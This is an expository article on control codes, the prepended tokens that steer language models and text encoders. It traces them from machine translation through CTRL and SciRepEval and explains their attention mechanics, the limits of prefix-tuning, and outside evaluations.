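# Control codes: how a prepended token steers language models and text encoders

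## What is a control code?

A control code is a token, or a short run of tokens, placed before a text to signal what kind of output a language model should produce. In *SciRepEval*, Singh, D'Arcy and colleagues (2022) trained a model that turns a scientific paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers for other software to use. The list changes with the control code, even when the text and the model's weights, the millions of numbers it acquired in training, stay the same. If CLF, the code for classification, comes before an abstract on protein folding, the model returns a list suited to a simple classifier that sorts papers into fields of study. If PRX, the code for proximity, comes before the same abstract, the list instead puts the paper close to related work, such as the papers it cites.

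Control codes also steer models that generate text. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) prompted their model with "A knife" under two codes. The Horror code produced a passage with a scream and a spider in tears, while the Reviews code produced a review that praised the knife as a tool and rated it 4.0.

### Tokens, encoders and embeddings

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token. Training adjusts these vectors along with the rest of the model's weights. A control code can be a new token added to the vocabulary. Singh and colleagues added four, each with a vector of random numbers that acquired meaning during training.

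Most language models today are transformers, which stack many layers built mainly on self-attention. Self-attention replaces each element of a sequence with a weighted average of the others, as Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues explain in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). A control code is an element like any other, and because it comes first, even a model that processes text strictly from left to right can attend to it at every step.

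A text generator, such as CTRL or a chatbot, reads from left to right and repeatedly predicts the next token. A text encoder reads the whole text in both directions and turns it into vectors rather than writing new text. The two differ less in construction than in use. The paired models in *Seq vs Seq* (2025) share one configuration and differ only in the direction of attention and the training objective. Translation systems often combine the two, using an encoder to read the source sentence and a decoder to write the translation.

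An encoder produces one vector per token, but a search engine or a classifier needs a single vector for the whole text, called its embedding. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), the embedding can be the vector of a marker token or the average of all the token vectors. SciRepEval uses the vector at the control code's position.

### What sets a code apart

Singh and colleagues define control codes as "token(s) pre-pended to the input as additional signals for the model". That definition alone would cover almost anything a user types before a text. A control code differs from other prepended text because the model was trained on many examples of one kind with the same code in front, and so learned what tends to go with it.

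An ordinary language model learns p(x), the probability of a text x. Keskar and colleagues trained their model on texts with codes in front, so it learned p(x | c), the probability of a text x given a code c. Training still consists of predicting the next token and correcting the weights, but every prediction can now depend on c. Similarly, an encoder with control codes takes a text and a code and returns one embedding, so the same text can produce a different embedding with a different code.

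An ordinary prompt also comes first and also shifts what follows, but the model has to guess what the prompt implies. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, put this in a formula. Suppose the training texts come from two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit. A model without codes in effect computes

p(next token | text so far) = sum over sources of p(next token | text so far, source) × p(source | text so far)

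The last factor is the model's estimate of the source. Whoever writes the text controls this estimate. For example, a few Reddit-like sentences can make the model continue in the style of Reddit. A code that names the source makes the estimate unnecessary, so the factor drops out.

In a real network, unlike this ideal case, the code and the text usually arrive through the same input, and strong cues in the text can still outweigh the code. Castillo and colleagues therefore moved their signals out of the text and into a separate encoder that the text cannot alter. Their model, Mancelle-3B, is more a descendant of control codes than an example of them.

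Their analysis also implies that a model learns to use any such signal, including a control code, only to the extent that the signal helps it predict something the preceding text doesn't already reveal.

An instruction describes the task in a free sentence of everyday language, while a control code comes from a closed list. Two of the embedding models in *Lend Me Your Eyes* (2026) show the difference. The model e5-large-v2 takes the fixed prefix "query:" before a text, which is a control code in ordinary words. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, in its instruction mode, takes "Instruct:", then a description of the task, then the text. A user can write an instruction that nobody has written before and the model may still follow it, but a code that never occurred in training has no learned meaning.

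Adapters do a similar job from inside the network. They are small trainable modules that engineers insert between a model's layers, one per task or format, while freezing the original weights. In *Efficient Task Adaptation in Large Language Models*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) sort methods by whether the task information sits in the weights, in the prompt, or in vectors injected into the running model. Adapters belong to the first group. They report that adapters perform well and stably, but that a server has to load the right module for each request, which makes it awkward to process requests for different tasks together. Prompts need no access to the weights, but results can vary widely with their wording.

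A control code enters the model through the input, as a prompt does, but its meaning is stored in the model's weights. In SciRepEval, each code adds 768 trainable parameters to the model, while each adapter adds about a million.

### Ancestors in translation

The idea developed in machine translation, where the source sentence often leaves out information the translator needs. For example, English uses "you" for both the familiar *du* and the polite *Sie* in German. In *Controlling Politeness in Neural Machine Translation via Side Constraints*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016) used grammatical rules to label the German sentences in a set of film subtitles as familiar, polite or neutral, and added matching tokens to their English counterparts. Users of the trained model could then choose the form of address by choosing the token.

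Kobus, Crego and Senellart (2016), in *Domain Control for Neural Machine Translation*, extended this from politeness to subject matter. The English word "administer" has different French translations in medical and political texts, so they tagged each sentence with one of six domains, among them medicine, news and tourism. They tried a single token per sentence and, alternatively, a tag on every word. Both teams' single tokens are like control codes, except that they come at the end of the sentence instead of the start.

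*Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (Johnson, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) moved the token to the front of the input, where it named the language to translate into. This let one model handle many language pairs without any change to its architecture. Google supported more than 100 languages at the time, and a separate model for every pair would have meant some 10,000 models. In a trial with twelve language pairs, a single model with 255 million parameters translated an average of 5.6 percent worse than twelve separate models with 3 billion parameters in total. With a larger shared model of 650 million parameters, the loss was 2.5 percent.

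Johnson and colleagues also gave the model mixtures of two language tokens, such as part Japanese and part Korean. The output rarely mixed the two languages, and usually switched from one to the other when the mixture reached about half and half.

T5, from Raffel and colleagues, uses plain words instead of an artificial token. To request a German translation, the user puts "translate English to German:" before the sentence; other tasks have other prefixes. Raffel and colleagues report that changing the exact wording "had limited impact", and they did not look into it much further. This is weak evidence about whether prefixes matter in general, because they mostly fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each task, and a copy trained only on German translation hardly needs a prefix to identify the task.

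Keskar and colleagues cite both the domain tags and the language token as models for their own codes. CTRL is one of three later systems that put the device to quite different uses:

- In CTRL a domain code names a source of text, such as Wikipedia or Amazon reviews.
- In UL2, a language model from Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *UL2*, the mode tokens [R], [S] and [X] name a training objective, meaning a particular way of hiding parts of a text for the model to restore.
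- In SciRepEval a format code names a task format, that is, the use that someone will make of the embedding.

Choosing a code is easier in some of these systems than in others. Someone who wants a product review knows which source to name, but it is much less obvious which gap-filling task most resembles, say, summarising a news story.

### Four tests of reliability

A model can ignore a code, or it can respond to the code and do no better for it. Four questions separate these cases.

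1. Does the code change the output? The same text goes in under different codes, and the results should differ in the expected way.
2. Does the right code beat no code? The comparison may be with the same model minus its code, or with another model that trained without codes.
3. Does a wrong code do harm? The wrong-code test runs a task with a code that belongs to another task.
4. Does the effect hold on held-out tasks, whose data the model did not see in training?

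Sennrich and colleagues tested politeness tokens on 2,000 subtitles whose English contained "you". Without a token, their system produced 351 polite translations and 1,471 familiar ones. With the polite token on every sentence, it produced 1,728 polite and 64 familiar. The token did not always change the output. For example, "You foolish boy" came out in the familiar form whatever the token, presumably because speakers don't use the polite form when calling a boy foolish.

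The token also affected translation quality, which is usually measured by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation. The system scored 20.7 with no token and 23.9 when each sentence carried the token that matched the human translation. A wrong code does the most damage when it pulls the model furthest from what it would do without one. Putting the polite token on every sentence lowered the score from 20.7 to 17.9, while putting the familiar token on every sentence lowered it by only half a point, because the system already tended to use the familiar form.

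The gain from the right token shrank from 3.2 points to 1.4 on a random sample of subtitles, many of which address nobody, so the benefit depends heavily on which texts the testers pick. Sennrich and colleagues also left the token off half of the training sentences so that the system would still work without one. If a model has never been trained without its code, leaving the code out puts it in an unfamiliar situation, and a poor score there may exaggerate the code's benefit.

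Domain tags did less well. Compared with a system trained on the same data without tags, the single token used by Kobus and colleagues raised the score in four domains and lowered it in two, never by more than 0.64 BLEU. One likely reason is that the domain is usually clear from the sentence itself. A separate classifier, given only the sentence, picked the right domain in 83 to 98 percent of cases. But tagging every word with the same information improved all six domains, by 0.26 to 0.92 points, so how strongly the signal enters the model evidently matters too.

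Kobus and colleagues ran the wrong-code test only on the version with a tag on every word. Texts about information technology scored 54.6 with the right tag and 10 to 14 points lower with the wrong one. News, which is similar to parliamentary text, lost only 0.8 points under the parliamentary tag.

Johnson and colleagues tested control codes on a held-out task. They trained one model to translate from Portuguese into English and from English into Spanish, then gave it Portuguese sentences with the token for Spanish, a combination it had never seen. It scored 21.6 BLEU. A second model, also trained on the reverse directions, scored 24.8. Both scores are well below those of a system trained directly on Portuguese and Spanish (31.5) and of translating into English first and then into Spanish (30.9).

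The token carried over less well between less related languages. Translation from Spanish to Japanese scored 9.1, about half the 18.0 achieved by translating through English. For Portuguese and Spanish, further training on less than about a tenth of the direct system's data closed the gap, and the second model scored 31.8.

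## How can one added token change a model's whole output?

In the politeness experiment by Sennrich and colleagues, adding one token to each sentence switched well over a thousand translations from the familiar form to the polite one. A single token can have this much effect in a transformer because every later position can attend to it in every layer.

### The arithmetic of one attention layer

An attention layer multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. To compute the output for one position, the layer scores every token by taking the dot product of that position's query and the token's key. (A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results.) The layer then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of these powers over all tokens, so that the results add up to 1. These results are the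 attention weights, and the output is the weighted average of the values.

Putting a code before the text adds one term to that sum. Let T be the text tokens' part of the sum and C the code's part. The code's weight is then a = C / (C + T). The layer used to divide each text token's exponential by T and now divides it by C + T, so the token's weight shrinks by the factor T / (C + T), which equals 1 − a. If o is the output without the code and v is the code's value vector, the new output is

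a·v + (1 − a)·o

As long as the keys and values of the text stay fixed, every text token loses the same fraction of its weight, so the ratios between the weights don't change.

Suppose the text has two tokens with values (1, 0) and (0, 1) and weights of 1/2 each. The output is (0.5, 0.5). Now add a code with value (2, 0) and a weight of 1/2. The text tokens' weights drop to 1/4 each, and the output becomes ½·(2, 0) + ½·(0.5, 0.5) = (1.25, 0.25). The first entry has more than doubled and the second has halved, although the two text tokens still have equal weights.

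*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) derives this formula for prefix-tuning, a method that freezes the model's weights and trains a few vectors, together called a tuned prefix, placed before the text in every layer. With a single vector, v is the same for every text, and the text affects only the size of a. The tuned prefix therefore pushes the outputs at all positions towards the same point, by different amounts. Petrov and colleagues confirmed this in the first layer of LLaMA, a language model from Meta.

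A single code can get a large attention weight even among hundreds of tokens, because the weights depend exponentially on the scores. If all scores were equal, a code in front of a 200-token abstract would get a weight of 1/201. With a score 5.3 (the natural logarithm of 200) higher than the others, it gets half of the total, and training can adjust the code's vector until it gets such a score. But *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that longer tuned prefixes change a model's attention pattern more, and predicts little change when the input is long compared with the prefix.

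A large attention weight doesn't prove that a code has much influence. The code changes the output by a·(v − o), which is small if v is close to o, and later layers may not use that change. In an experiment in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (2026), lengthening a tuned prefix from 2 vectors to 32 raised its share of attention from 0.191 to 0.296, but accuracy only rose from 0.641 to 0.645. This is an extreme case, because a flaw in the set-up had made all the vectors identical, so the share had to rise as their number grew.

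### When the embedding comes from the code's position

At the text positions, the code only adds one more key and value to attend to. SciRepEval takes the embedding from the code's own position, where the code also supplies the query. Attention scores depend on the query, so two codes can weight the same text tokens quite differently.

Suppose the same two tokens have keys equal to their values, (1, 0) and (0, 1). A code with the query (1.1, 0) produces scores of 1.1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 3 and 1, so the weights are about 3/4 and 1/4. A code with the query (0, 1.1) reverses these weights. Ignoring the weight each code gives itself, the first code produces the embedding (0.75, 0.25) and the second produces (0.25, 0.75). If the tokens were "protein" and "simulation", the first code would put the abstract nearer to biology and the second would put it nearer to computing.

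In a generator such as CTRL, which reads left to right, the first token can attend only to itself, so in each layer the vector at its position is the same for every text. In an encoder, which reads in both directions, the vector at the code's position contains a mixture of the text after one layer, and that mixture depends on the code's query. From the next layer on, v therefore varies with the text, and the text positions can draw on the mixture.

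### What later layers add

Each layer adds its output to its input and passes the sum on. The code's contribution therefore becomes part of every text token's vector, and the next layer computes its queries, keys and values from these changed vectors. This can change the ratios between the text tokens' attention weights, which the code could not affect in the first layer.

The first example shows this if the two tokens' own vectors are also (1, 0) and (0, 1). They leave the first layer as (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5) without the code, and as (2.25, 0.25) and (1.25, 1.25) with it. Suppose the second layer uses these vectors directly as queries and keys. Without the code, the second token's score is 2.5 with itself and 1.5 with the first token, so its weight on itself is about 2.7 times its weight on the first token. With the code, both scores are 3.125, so the weights are equal.

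Petrov and colleagues analyzed this effect in general and found it more limited than the effect of retraining. The prefix adds terms to the second layer's scores, but each new term depends on only one text token. The prefix can only make the part of the score that compares two text tokens larger or smaller.

Small feed-forward networks between the attention layers process each position separately. Because they are nonlinear, a constant push can switch them from one result to a completely different one. Petrov and colleagues studied this by training a one-layer transformer on lists of numbers. Each list came with one of four answers, chosen at random: the list in ascending order, the list in descending order, or the list with 1 or 2 added to every number. Nothing in the input indicated the task, so the model got each one right only 22 to 25 percent of the time. A tuned prefix for one task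 raised accuracy on it to between 90 and 98 percent. They attribute this to the attention layer working on all four tasks in parallel, with the push then selecting which answer the feed-forward network passes on. The model's internal vectors formed a separate cluster for each prefix, which fits this account.

A text generator also conditions on its own output. In the list experiment, the first number of the answer already reveals the task, so the prefix matters mainly for that first step. The loss on each token, which training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. A prefix that identifies one of four equally likely tasks lowers the loss by ln 4, or about 1.39, on the first number and by very little after that.

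This helps explain how a short prompt can strongly affect a model's output while barely changing its average loss per token. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied hard prompts, which consist of ordinary tokens instead of freely chosen vectors. They proved that when the answer is much longer than the prompt, the prompt barely changes the average loss per token. Their calculation supplies the correct earlier part of the answer at every step, so it doesn't measure how an early mistake would affect the rest. Over an answer of 1,000 tokens, a saving of 1.39 in total loss averages only 0.0014 per token, but without that saving the model would start on the right answer only one time in four.

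### What a frozen model can't learn from a prefix

In the list experiment, the model was trained on all four tasks before a prefix was added. To test a new task, Petrov and colleagues trained a one-layer model only to sort in ascending order, which it did with 91 percent accuracy, and then tried to teach it to sort in descending order. Retraining all the weights gave 85 percent accuracy on the new task, while tuning a prefix gave 0 percent. The model had learned to attend to the smallest numbers first, and the prefix could not reverse that order.

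The results were more mixed in larger models. With a tuned prefix, a 40-layer model that had learned the four tasks could sort a list and then add 1 to every number with 93 percent accuracy, although it had never seen that combination. It reached only 1 percent when it had to replace each number with how often it occurs in the list, which requires finding matching numbers. That task is not especially hard, since LoRA, a method that trains small corrections to the weight matrices, reached 92 percent on it in a four-layer model. A tuned prefix with the same number of trainable parameters scored 0 in that model.

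In 2023 Petrov and colleagues concluded that prefix-tuning is "strictly less expressive than full fine-tuning", but in the version published the following year they wrote "potentially less expressive". They studied toy models and left open how far the limits apply to large ones. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* disputes that fixed attention explains prefix-tuning's weak results, because in its measurements on large language models, tuned prefixes changed attention patterns considerably and still performed badly. Those changes are consistent with Petrov and colleagues' theorem, which fixes only the ratios of attention among text tokens within a single layer, but the finding suggests that something else also holds prefix-tuning back.

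Petrov, Torr and Bibi then proved a result that seems to suggest the opposite. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024) shows that a single attention head with suitable weights can approximate any continuous function on a sphere to any desired accuracy, given a long enough tuned prefix. For functions that turn one sequence of T vectors into another, T + 2 attention layers are enough.

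The construction works like a lookup table. Each vector in the prefix stores a sample input as a key and the desired output for that input as its value. The answer for a new input is an average of the stored values, weighted toward the samples nearest to that input. In the formula, a is close to 1, so the text's own contribution o almost disappears, and v becomes a mixture of many values that depends on the input.

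Petrov set out to prove a fundamental limit on prompting and, by his own account, proved himself wrong. His doctoral thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation* (2025), explains why the two theorems are nonetheless compatible. The first concerns how the input tokens attend to one another, while the second relies on how the input attends to the prompt.

The lookup table can require a very long prefix. With m the dimension of the sphere and ε the permitted error, the bound on the prefix length grows like ε to the power −(10 + 14m + 4m²). For m = 8, the smallest case the theorem covers, the exponent is −378, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 2 to the power 378. The prefix actually required may be shorter, because Petrov and colleagues don't claim their bound is tight. They also concede that a model trained on real data is unlikely to have the weights this construction needs.

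Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, proved that special weights are unnecessary, since one attention layer with random, untrained weights almost surely suffices. Their prompt makes the layer imitate kernel regression, a classical statistical method that predicts a value by averaging known values nearby. The prompt needs one vector per known value, and the vectors must get longer as the number of values grows. So frozen weights are not an obstacle in principle, provided the prompt can contain many vectors of arbitrary size.

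By contrast, a control code is a single token from a short list, which limits what it can select. Petrov and colleagues quantified this limit. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V to the power V ways to assign an output token to every input token, but one added token can select at most V of them. When they prompted a version of LLaMA with each of its 32,000 tokens, they got 24,426 different continuations. Yu and colleagues similarly argue that there are fewer short hard prompts than possible answers. By this count, SciRepEval's four codes can select at most four ways of embedding a text. Because a code can't describe a task, it can only select one that the weights already cover.

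Developers normally train control codes together with the rest of the model, so its weights learn to respond to them. Training can change the query and key matrices so that text positions attend to the code where it is useful, and it can change the feed-forward networks so that they respond to the resulting change in their input. It can also create new attention patterns for the code to select. In the four-task model, for example, one attention head attended to the largest numbers first and another to the smallest. The model trained only to sort in ascending order had no pattern for descending order, so the prefix could not select one.

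Adding a new code to a frozen model gives up all of this. Such a code is even weaker than a tuned prefix, because its vector enters only at the input layer. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), which introduced the method, reports that performance dropped significantly when training adjusted only the input vectors.

### How a code acquires its meaning

Adding a token does very little unless the token has been trained. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) compares tuned prefixes with random vectors of the same length in three language models. The tuned prefixes strongly shifted the models' preference between two answers, while the random vectors barely changed it.

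Training changes a code's vector only in directions that lower the loss. For a text generator, the most a code can save on average is the average of

log p(next token | text so far, code) − log p(next token | text so far)

The saving is the information the code carries about the next token beyond what the text so far provides. If that text always determines the code, the saving is zero.

Suppose a training set contains equal numbers of product reviews and horror stories. At a certain point, the next word is "stars" in 20 percent of the reviews and in none of the stories. If the text so far is equally likely to be either kind, a model without codes should give "stars" a probability of 0.1. With a code for reviews, it can give 0.2, which lowers the loss on that word by ln 2, or about 0.69. If the earlier text already makes a review 99 percent likely, the model gives 0.198 without the code,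 and adding the code lowers the loss by only 0.01. Training therefore gives the model the most reason to learn the code near the start of a text, where few earlier words show which kind of text it is.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes prompting in general in much the same way. In this account, a trained model behaves like a Bayesian predictor, which starts from the mix of data it was trained on and updates on evidence from the prompt or the text itself. The small gains that Kobus and colleagues got from a single domain tag fit this account.

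A redundant code can still influence the output. If code and text always agree in training, the model can reach the same loss by relying on either one. The data then doesn't determine what the model will do when a user pairs a code with the wrong kind of text, which is what the wrong-code test measures. Developers who want the model to follow the code need training examples in which only the code determines the right output, such as the same English sentence with an informal translation under one token and a polite translation under the other.

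Encoders also learn to use a control code only when it lowers their training loss, which measures how well the embedding serves a task rather than how well the model predicts the next token. Format codes can lower that loss when different tasks need different embeddings of the same text. If one embedding of an abstract worked equally well for classification and for finding related papers, producing different embeddings for the CLF and PRX codes would not lower the loss.

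## How did CTRL use codes to set style and content?

Salesforce Research released CTRL in 2019. With 1.63 billion parameters, it was the largest publicly available language model at the time. Keskar and colleagues trained it on 140 GB of text from Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg, Amazon reviews, news sites, 45 Reddit communities and several other sources. They already knew where each text came from, so they could use its source as its control code instead of labeling the texts by hand.

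### Training with a code in front

CTRL computes p(x | c), the probability of a text x given a code c, as a product of next-token predictions:

p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | x₁, c) × ... × p(xₙ | x₁, ..., xₙ₋₁, c)

Under the Reviews code, the probability of "A knife is" is the probability of "A" given Reviews, times that of "knife" given Reviews and "A", times that of "is" given Reviews and "A knife". The code affects even the first word, where a model without codes has nothing to go on. Training minimises the loss

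L = −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, ..., xᵢ₋₁, c)

where the sum runs over every token of every training sequence.

Keskar and colleagues joined the texts into one long stream and cut it into sequences of 256 tokens, or 512 for a second version of the model. They then put the domain code, which names the source, at the front of every sequence. A novel of 100,000 tokens became about 400 sequences, each starting with the code Books.

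All other codes stayed inside the stream, usually at the start of a document. An Amazon review, for example, could start with "Rating:" and a number from 1.0 to 5.0. A sequence that began halfway through a long review had the Reviews code in front but no rating for that review. The model therefore had the domain code for every prediction in training, but the rating for only some.

### What the codes could specify

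A domain code sets the overall style. Given the prompt "Anarchism is", the Wikipedia code produced an encyclopedia entry that began by calling anarchism a political philosophy, while the Books code produced an old-fashioned tract that called it the only true form of socialism. Given "My neighbor is", the Relationships code produced a complaint that the neighbor was a jerk, and the Legal code produced text about a neighbor threatening to sue over a swimming pool.

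The developers chose the name of each domain code, but the code's meaning comes from the texts it labels in training. Horror labels posts from r/nosleep, a Reddit community for scary stories, and Diet labels posts from r/keto, a community about the low-carbohydrate keto diet. Someone who uses Diet therefore gets text that reflects that community's concerns and habits rather than general dietary advice.

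A second code after the domain code narrowed the output further. "Reviews Rating: 5.0" produced praise for a hair product, and "Reviews Rating: 1.0" produced a complaint about a flimsy phone case. For web pages, the second code was the page's address. Users could make up an address in the same format, and the model would write an article to fit. Keskar and colleagues tried a CNN address ending in "us-president-meets-british-pm" with three different years. The 2007 article was about George W. Bush and Tony Blair, the 2014 article about Barack Obama and David Cameron, and the 2018 article about Donald Trump and Theresa May. An address ending in "star-spotted" produced an astronomy story under CNN's domain and a sighting of the actress Winona Ryder under an entertainment site's domain.

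These codes control what a text looks like, but its facts can still be wrong. The 2007 address was dated 20 September, nearly three months after Blair had left office.

Two domain codes make the model perform a task. "Questions", followed by "Q:" and a question, makes it answer, and "Translation" takes a template with "English:" before the original and "French:" before the translation. Keskar and colleagues also combined codes that had not occurred together in training. When they put the English and German labels of the translation template under the Diet code, the model wrote several lines about losing ten kilograms, each in English and then in German. Under the Translation code, the text had switched after one sentence to a report by the European Parliament. They attribute the difference to the training data, in which the translations were single lines in random order and the diet posts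 ran over several lines. In a second example, they followed the Politics code with a French title, and the model continued in French in the form of a Reddit post.

CTRL also generates text almost deterministically. At each step, it divides the scores of tokens it has already used by about 1.2 to discourage repetition, then takes the most probable token. The same code and prompt therefore give nearly the same text every time, so when two outputs for one prompt differ, the cause is probably the code.

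### From a text back to its source

A model that gives the probability of a text under each code can also estimate which code fits a given text. Bayes' rule turns one into the other:

p(c | x) ∝ p(x | c) p(c)

Here p(c) is the prior, the probability of each source before considering the text. Keskar and colleagues use the term "source attribution" for working out a text's likely source. They first set the prior to each source's share of the training data, but this favored large sources too heavily, so they gave every source the same prior.

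Suppose a sentence is twice as likely under domain A as under B or C, but B supplied 80 percent of the training data.

| Domain | Relative likelihood | Result with equal priors | Share of training data | Result with that share as prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| B | 1 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| C | 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

With equal priors, A ranks first because the wording fits it best. With the data shares as priors, the products are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1, so B ranks first although the sentence is less typical of it. B would be the best guess for a sentence drawn at random from the training data. But that ranking mostly reflects the size of B, and Keskar and colleagues wanted to know which source the wording resembles.

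The prior matters most for short texts, because the likelihoods multiply with every token. If each token is 10 percent more likely under A than under B, A overcomes B's eightfold advantage in the prior after 22 tokens. Most of the published examples are single sentences shorter than that.

Some of CTRL's attributions are unsurprising. It attributed "My landlord is suing me for unpaid rent." to r/legaladvice, r/personalfinance and r/frugal, and the opening of a Shakespeare sonnet to Project Gutenberg. But a full stop could change the result. The top three sources for "Global warming is a lie." were, in order, r/unpopularopinion, r/conspiracy and r/science. Without the full stop, they were r/eli5 (where people ask for simple explanations), r/science and r/unpopularopinion.

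This can happen because adding a full stop multiplies each source's likelihood in the formula by one more factor, the probability of a full stop at that point under that code. In the example above, if a full stop were three times as likely under B as under A or C, the likelihoods would change from 2:1:1 to 2:3:1, and B would come first with equal priors.

CTRL's source attribution also depends more on a sentence's subject than on the opinion it expresses. For a sentence opposing women's right to vote, it ranked r/christianity first and r/atheism second. Keskar and colleagues warn that the method finds correlations in the training data and cannot be used to judge whether a statement is true.

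### How well the codes worked in outside tests

Keskar and colleagues wrote that control codes allow "predictable variation" in the output. They supported this with sample texts but did not report how often the output matched the code. Other teams reported some measurements when they compared CTRL with their own methods.

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) compared CTRL with PPLM, which steers an existing model without retraining it. At each step, PPLM adjusts the model's internal vectors so that a word list or a small classifier gives the text a higher score for the desired topic or sentiment. The comparison left out two of the paper's seven topics, military and space, because CTRL had no matching codes for them. Human judges saw one text from each system, without knowing which was which, and decided whether one, both or neither fitted the request.

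CTRL's texts were on topic 50 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for PPLM. CTRL did better on sentiment, with 76.7 percent against 70 percent. Both gaps are small given the number of texts. CTRL produced 100 for topic and 30 for sentiment, so the sentiment gap amounts to two texts. PPLM also had an advantage because it generated several texts and kept the best, while CTRL produced one per prompt.

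The results varied widely by topic. All 20 texts under the Christianity code counted as religious, but only half of those under Politics counted as political. The share of texts that matched their code was 40 percent for Science, 35 percent for Technologies and 25 percent for Legal.

For comparison, unsteered GPT-2, the OpenAI model that PPLM steers, stayed on these five topics in about 13 percent of texts and had the requested sentiment in 19 percent. This suggests that CTRL's codes had an effect, although GPT-2 is a different model and its scores come from a separate round of judging. Running CTRL without a code would not settle whether the codes had an effect, because every sequence in its training included one.

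*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020), a paper from a Salesforce team that included several of CTRL's developers, tested CTRL's review-rating codes on text from books. The team had CTRL continue 50 openings of book chapters, each at least 150 characters long, under "Reviews Rating: 5.0" and "Reviews Rating: 1.0". Human raters scored how positive the continuations were on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.86 with the 5.0 code and 2.90 with the 1.0 code, so the rating made almost no difference.

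The domain code in front of the rating had an unwanted effect, making more continuations read like Amazon reviews. Raters thought 29 percent of the continuations under the positive code and 32 percent of those under the negative code resembled such reviews, compared with 8 percent for a larger version of GPT-2 without any code. Under the lowest rating, the model continued one science fiction opening as a book review that called the book definitely worth reading and gave it 4.0. In training, a new rating could appear wherever a new review started, so the model could also write its own rating and then follow that instead of the user's.

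Krause and colleagues also tried the prompt "Books Rating:", hoping to combine the style of a book with the sentiment of a review. The positive and negative versions were usually identical for several sentences, and the rating had no noticeable effect on sentiment. Unlike the mixture of diet and translation, this combination failed, perhaps because ratings had only followed the Reviews code in training.

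The same two rating codes worked about three times in four in one study and not at all in the other. The prompts probably explain much of this difference. Dathathri and colleagues used openings such as "The chicken" and "The lake", which could begin almost any kind of text. A 150-character passage from a novel already establishes a genre, a tone and often a scene, so it narrows down the next word much more than a rating does. This fits the earlier point that a code helps most near the start of a text. But neither team varied the length of its prompts, and they asked their judges different questions, so this explanation remains an inference.

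### Separating the sentiment from the source

Krause and colleagues found a way to make codes like these more effective. They fine-tuned a small model on movie reviews, with one code for positive reviews and another for negative ones. When this model continued the book openings itself, the codes had a moderate effect, with average scores of 3.13 and 2.50, but raters thought more than half of the texts looked like movie reviews.

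In their method, GeDi, a larger model without codes writes the text, while the small model computes the probability of each possible next word under both codes. GeDi then raises the larger model's probabilities for words that fit the desired code. Suppose "film" has a probability of 0.02 under either code, while "wonderful" has 0.004 under the positive code and 0.001 under the negative one. By Bayes' rule with equal priors, "film" gives a probability of 0.5 that the text is positive, which is no evidence either way, and "wonderful" gives 0.8. Steering toward the positive code therefore promotes "wonderful" but not "film", because whatever the two codes share, such as their origin in movie reviews, cancels out.

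With this method, the averages on the same book openings moved apart to 3.85 and 1.85. Only 2 percent of the positive texts and 16 percent of the negative ones looked like movie reviews. The small model had evidently learned the difference between praise and complaint, but when it wrote the text itself, it also reproduced the other features of its source.

### A fixed list of codes

CTRL has a code for a topic only if its developers included one. Krause and colleagues replaced the code with "History", "Space" and "Education", words that CTRL had not been trained to use as codes. The History text was about what our ancestors ate and broke down into repetitions of "Eat" and "ha". The Space text mentioned survival in space, but then moved on to people who fall ill on vacation. These are single samples and were not scored.

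Adding new codes to CTRL takes more training, but less than training the model from scratch. The original training took about two weeks on 256 cores of Google's specialised TPU processors. In *Aspect-Controlled Neural Argument Generation*, Schiller, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020) trained CTRL for five days on one graphics processor to add codes for arguments on eight controversial topics. Each code consists of a topic, a stance and an aspect, such as "Nuclear Energy CON cancer". They used software to find these three features in 1.6 million sentences from the web, grouped the sentences that shared all three, and put the matching code in front of each group.

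The requested aspect, or a synonym of it, then appeared in 74 percent of the arguments from a model trained on general web pages and in 79 percent from one trained on Reddit comments. Schiller and colleagues also trained a model on web pages without sorting the sentences by aspect, and when they gave it the same codes, the aspect appeared only 8 percent of the time. The aspect words were in that model's training data, but not where they predicted the text that followed.

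Stance was also fairly reliable, with F1 scores between 0.78 and 0.83. (F1 combines the share of texts labeled "pro" that really are pro with the share of pro texts that get the label.) But Schiller and colleagues measured stance with the same classifier that had labeled their training data, so the scores may not reflect mistakes the model learned from it. The classifier also labeled about one in seven outputs as not an argument.

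### Everything else that comes with a source

Most of CTRL's codes name sources, so they reproduce unwanted features of those sources along with the wanted ones. Some of these features are only a nuisance. In *Topical Language Generation using Transformers*, Zandie and Mahoor (2021) complain that CTRL's texts contain stray labels such as "title", "text" and "Score", which come from the layout of Reddit posts. In their comparison on politics, CTRL also used the least varied vocabulary of the five systems. This may be partly because the politics code names a single Reddit community, and CTRL's nearly deterministic choice of words may also contribute.

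To study social bias in *BOLD*, Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021) collected 23,679 sentence openings from Wikipedia, six to nine words long, about professions, people, religions and political ideologies. They had CTRL complete them under three codes: Wikipedia, Opinion (from r/changemyview) and Thoughts (from r/showerthoughts). This is the largest test of whether CTRL's codes change its output with the weights and openings held constant.

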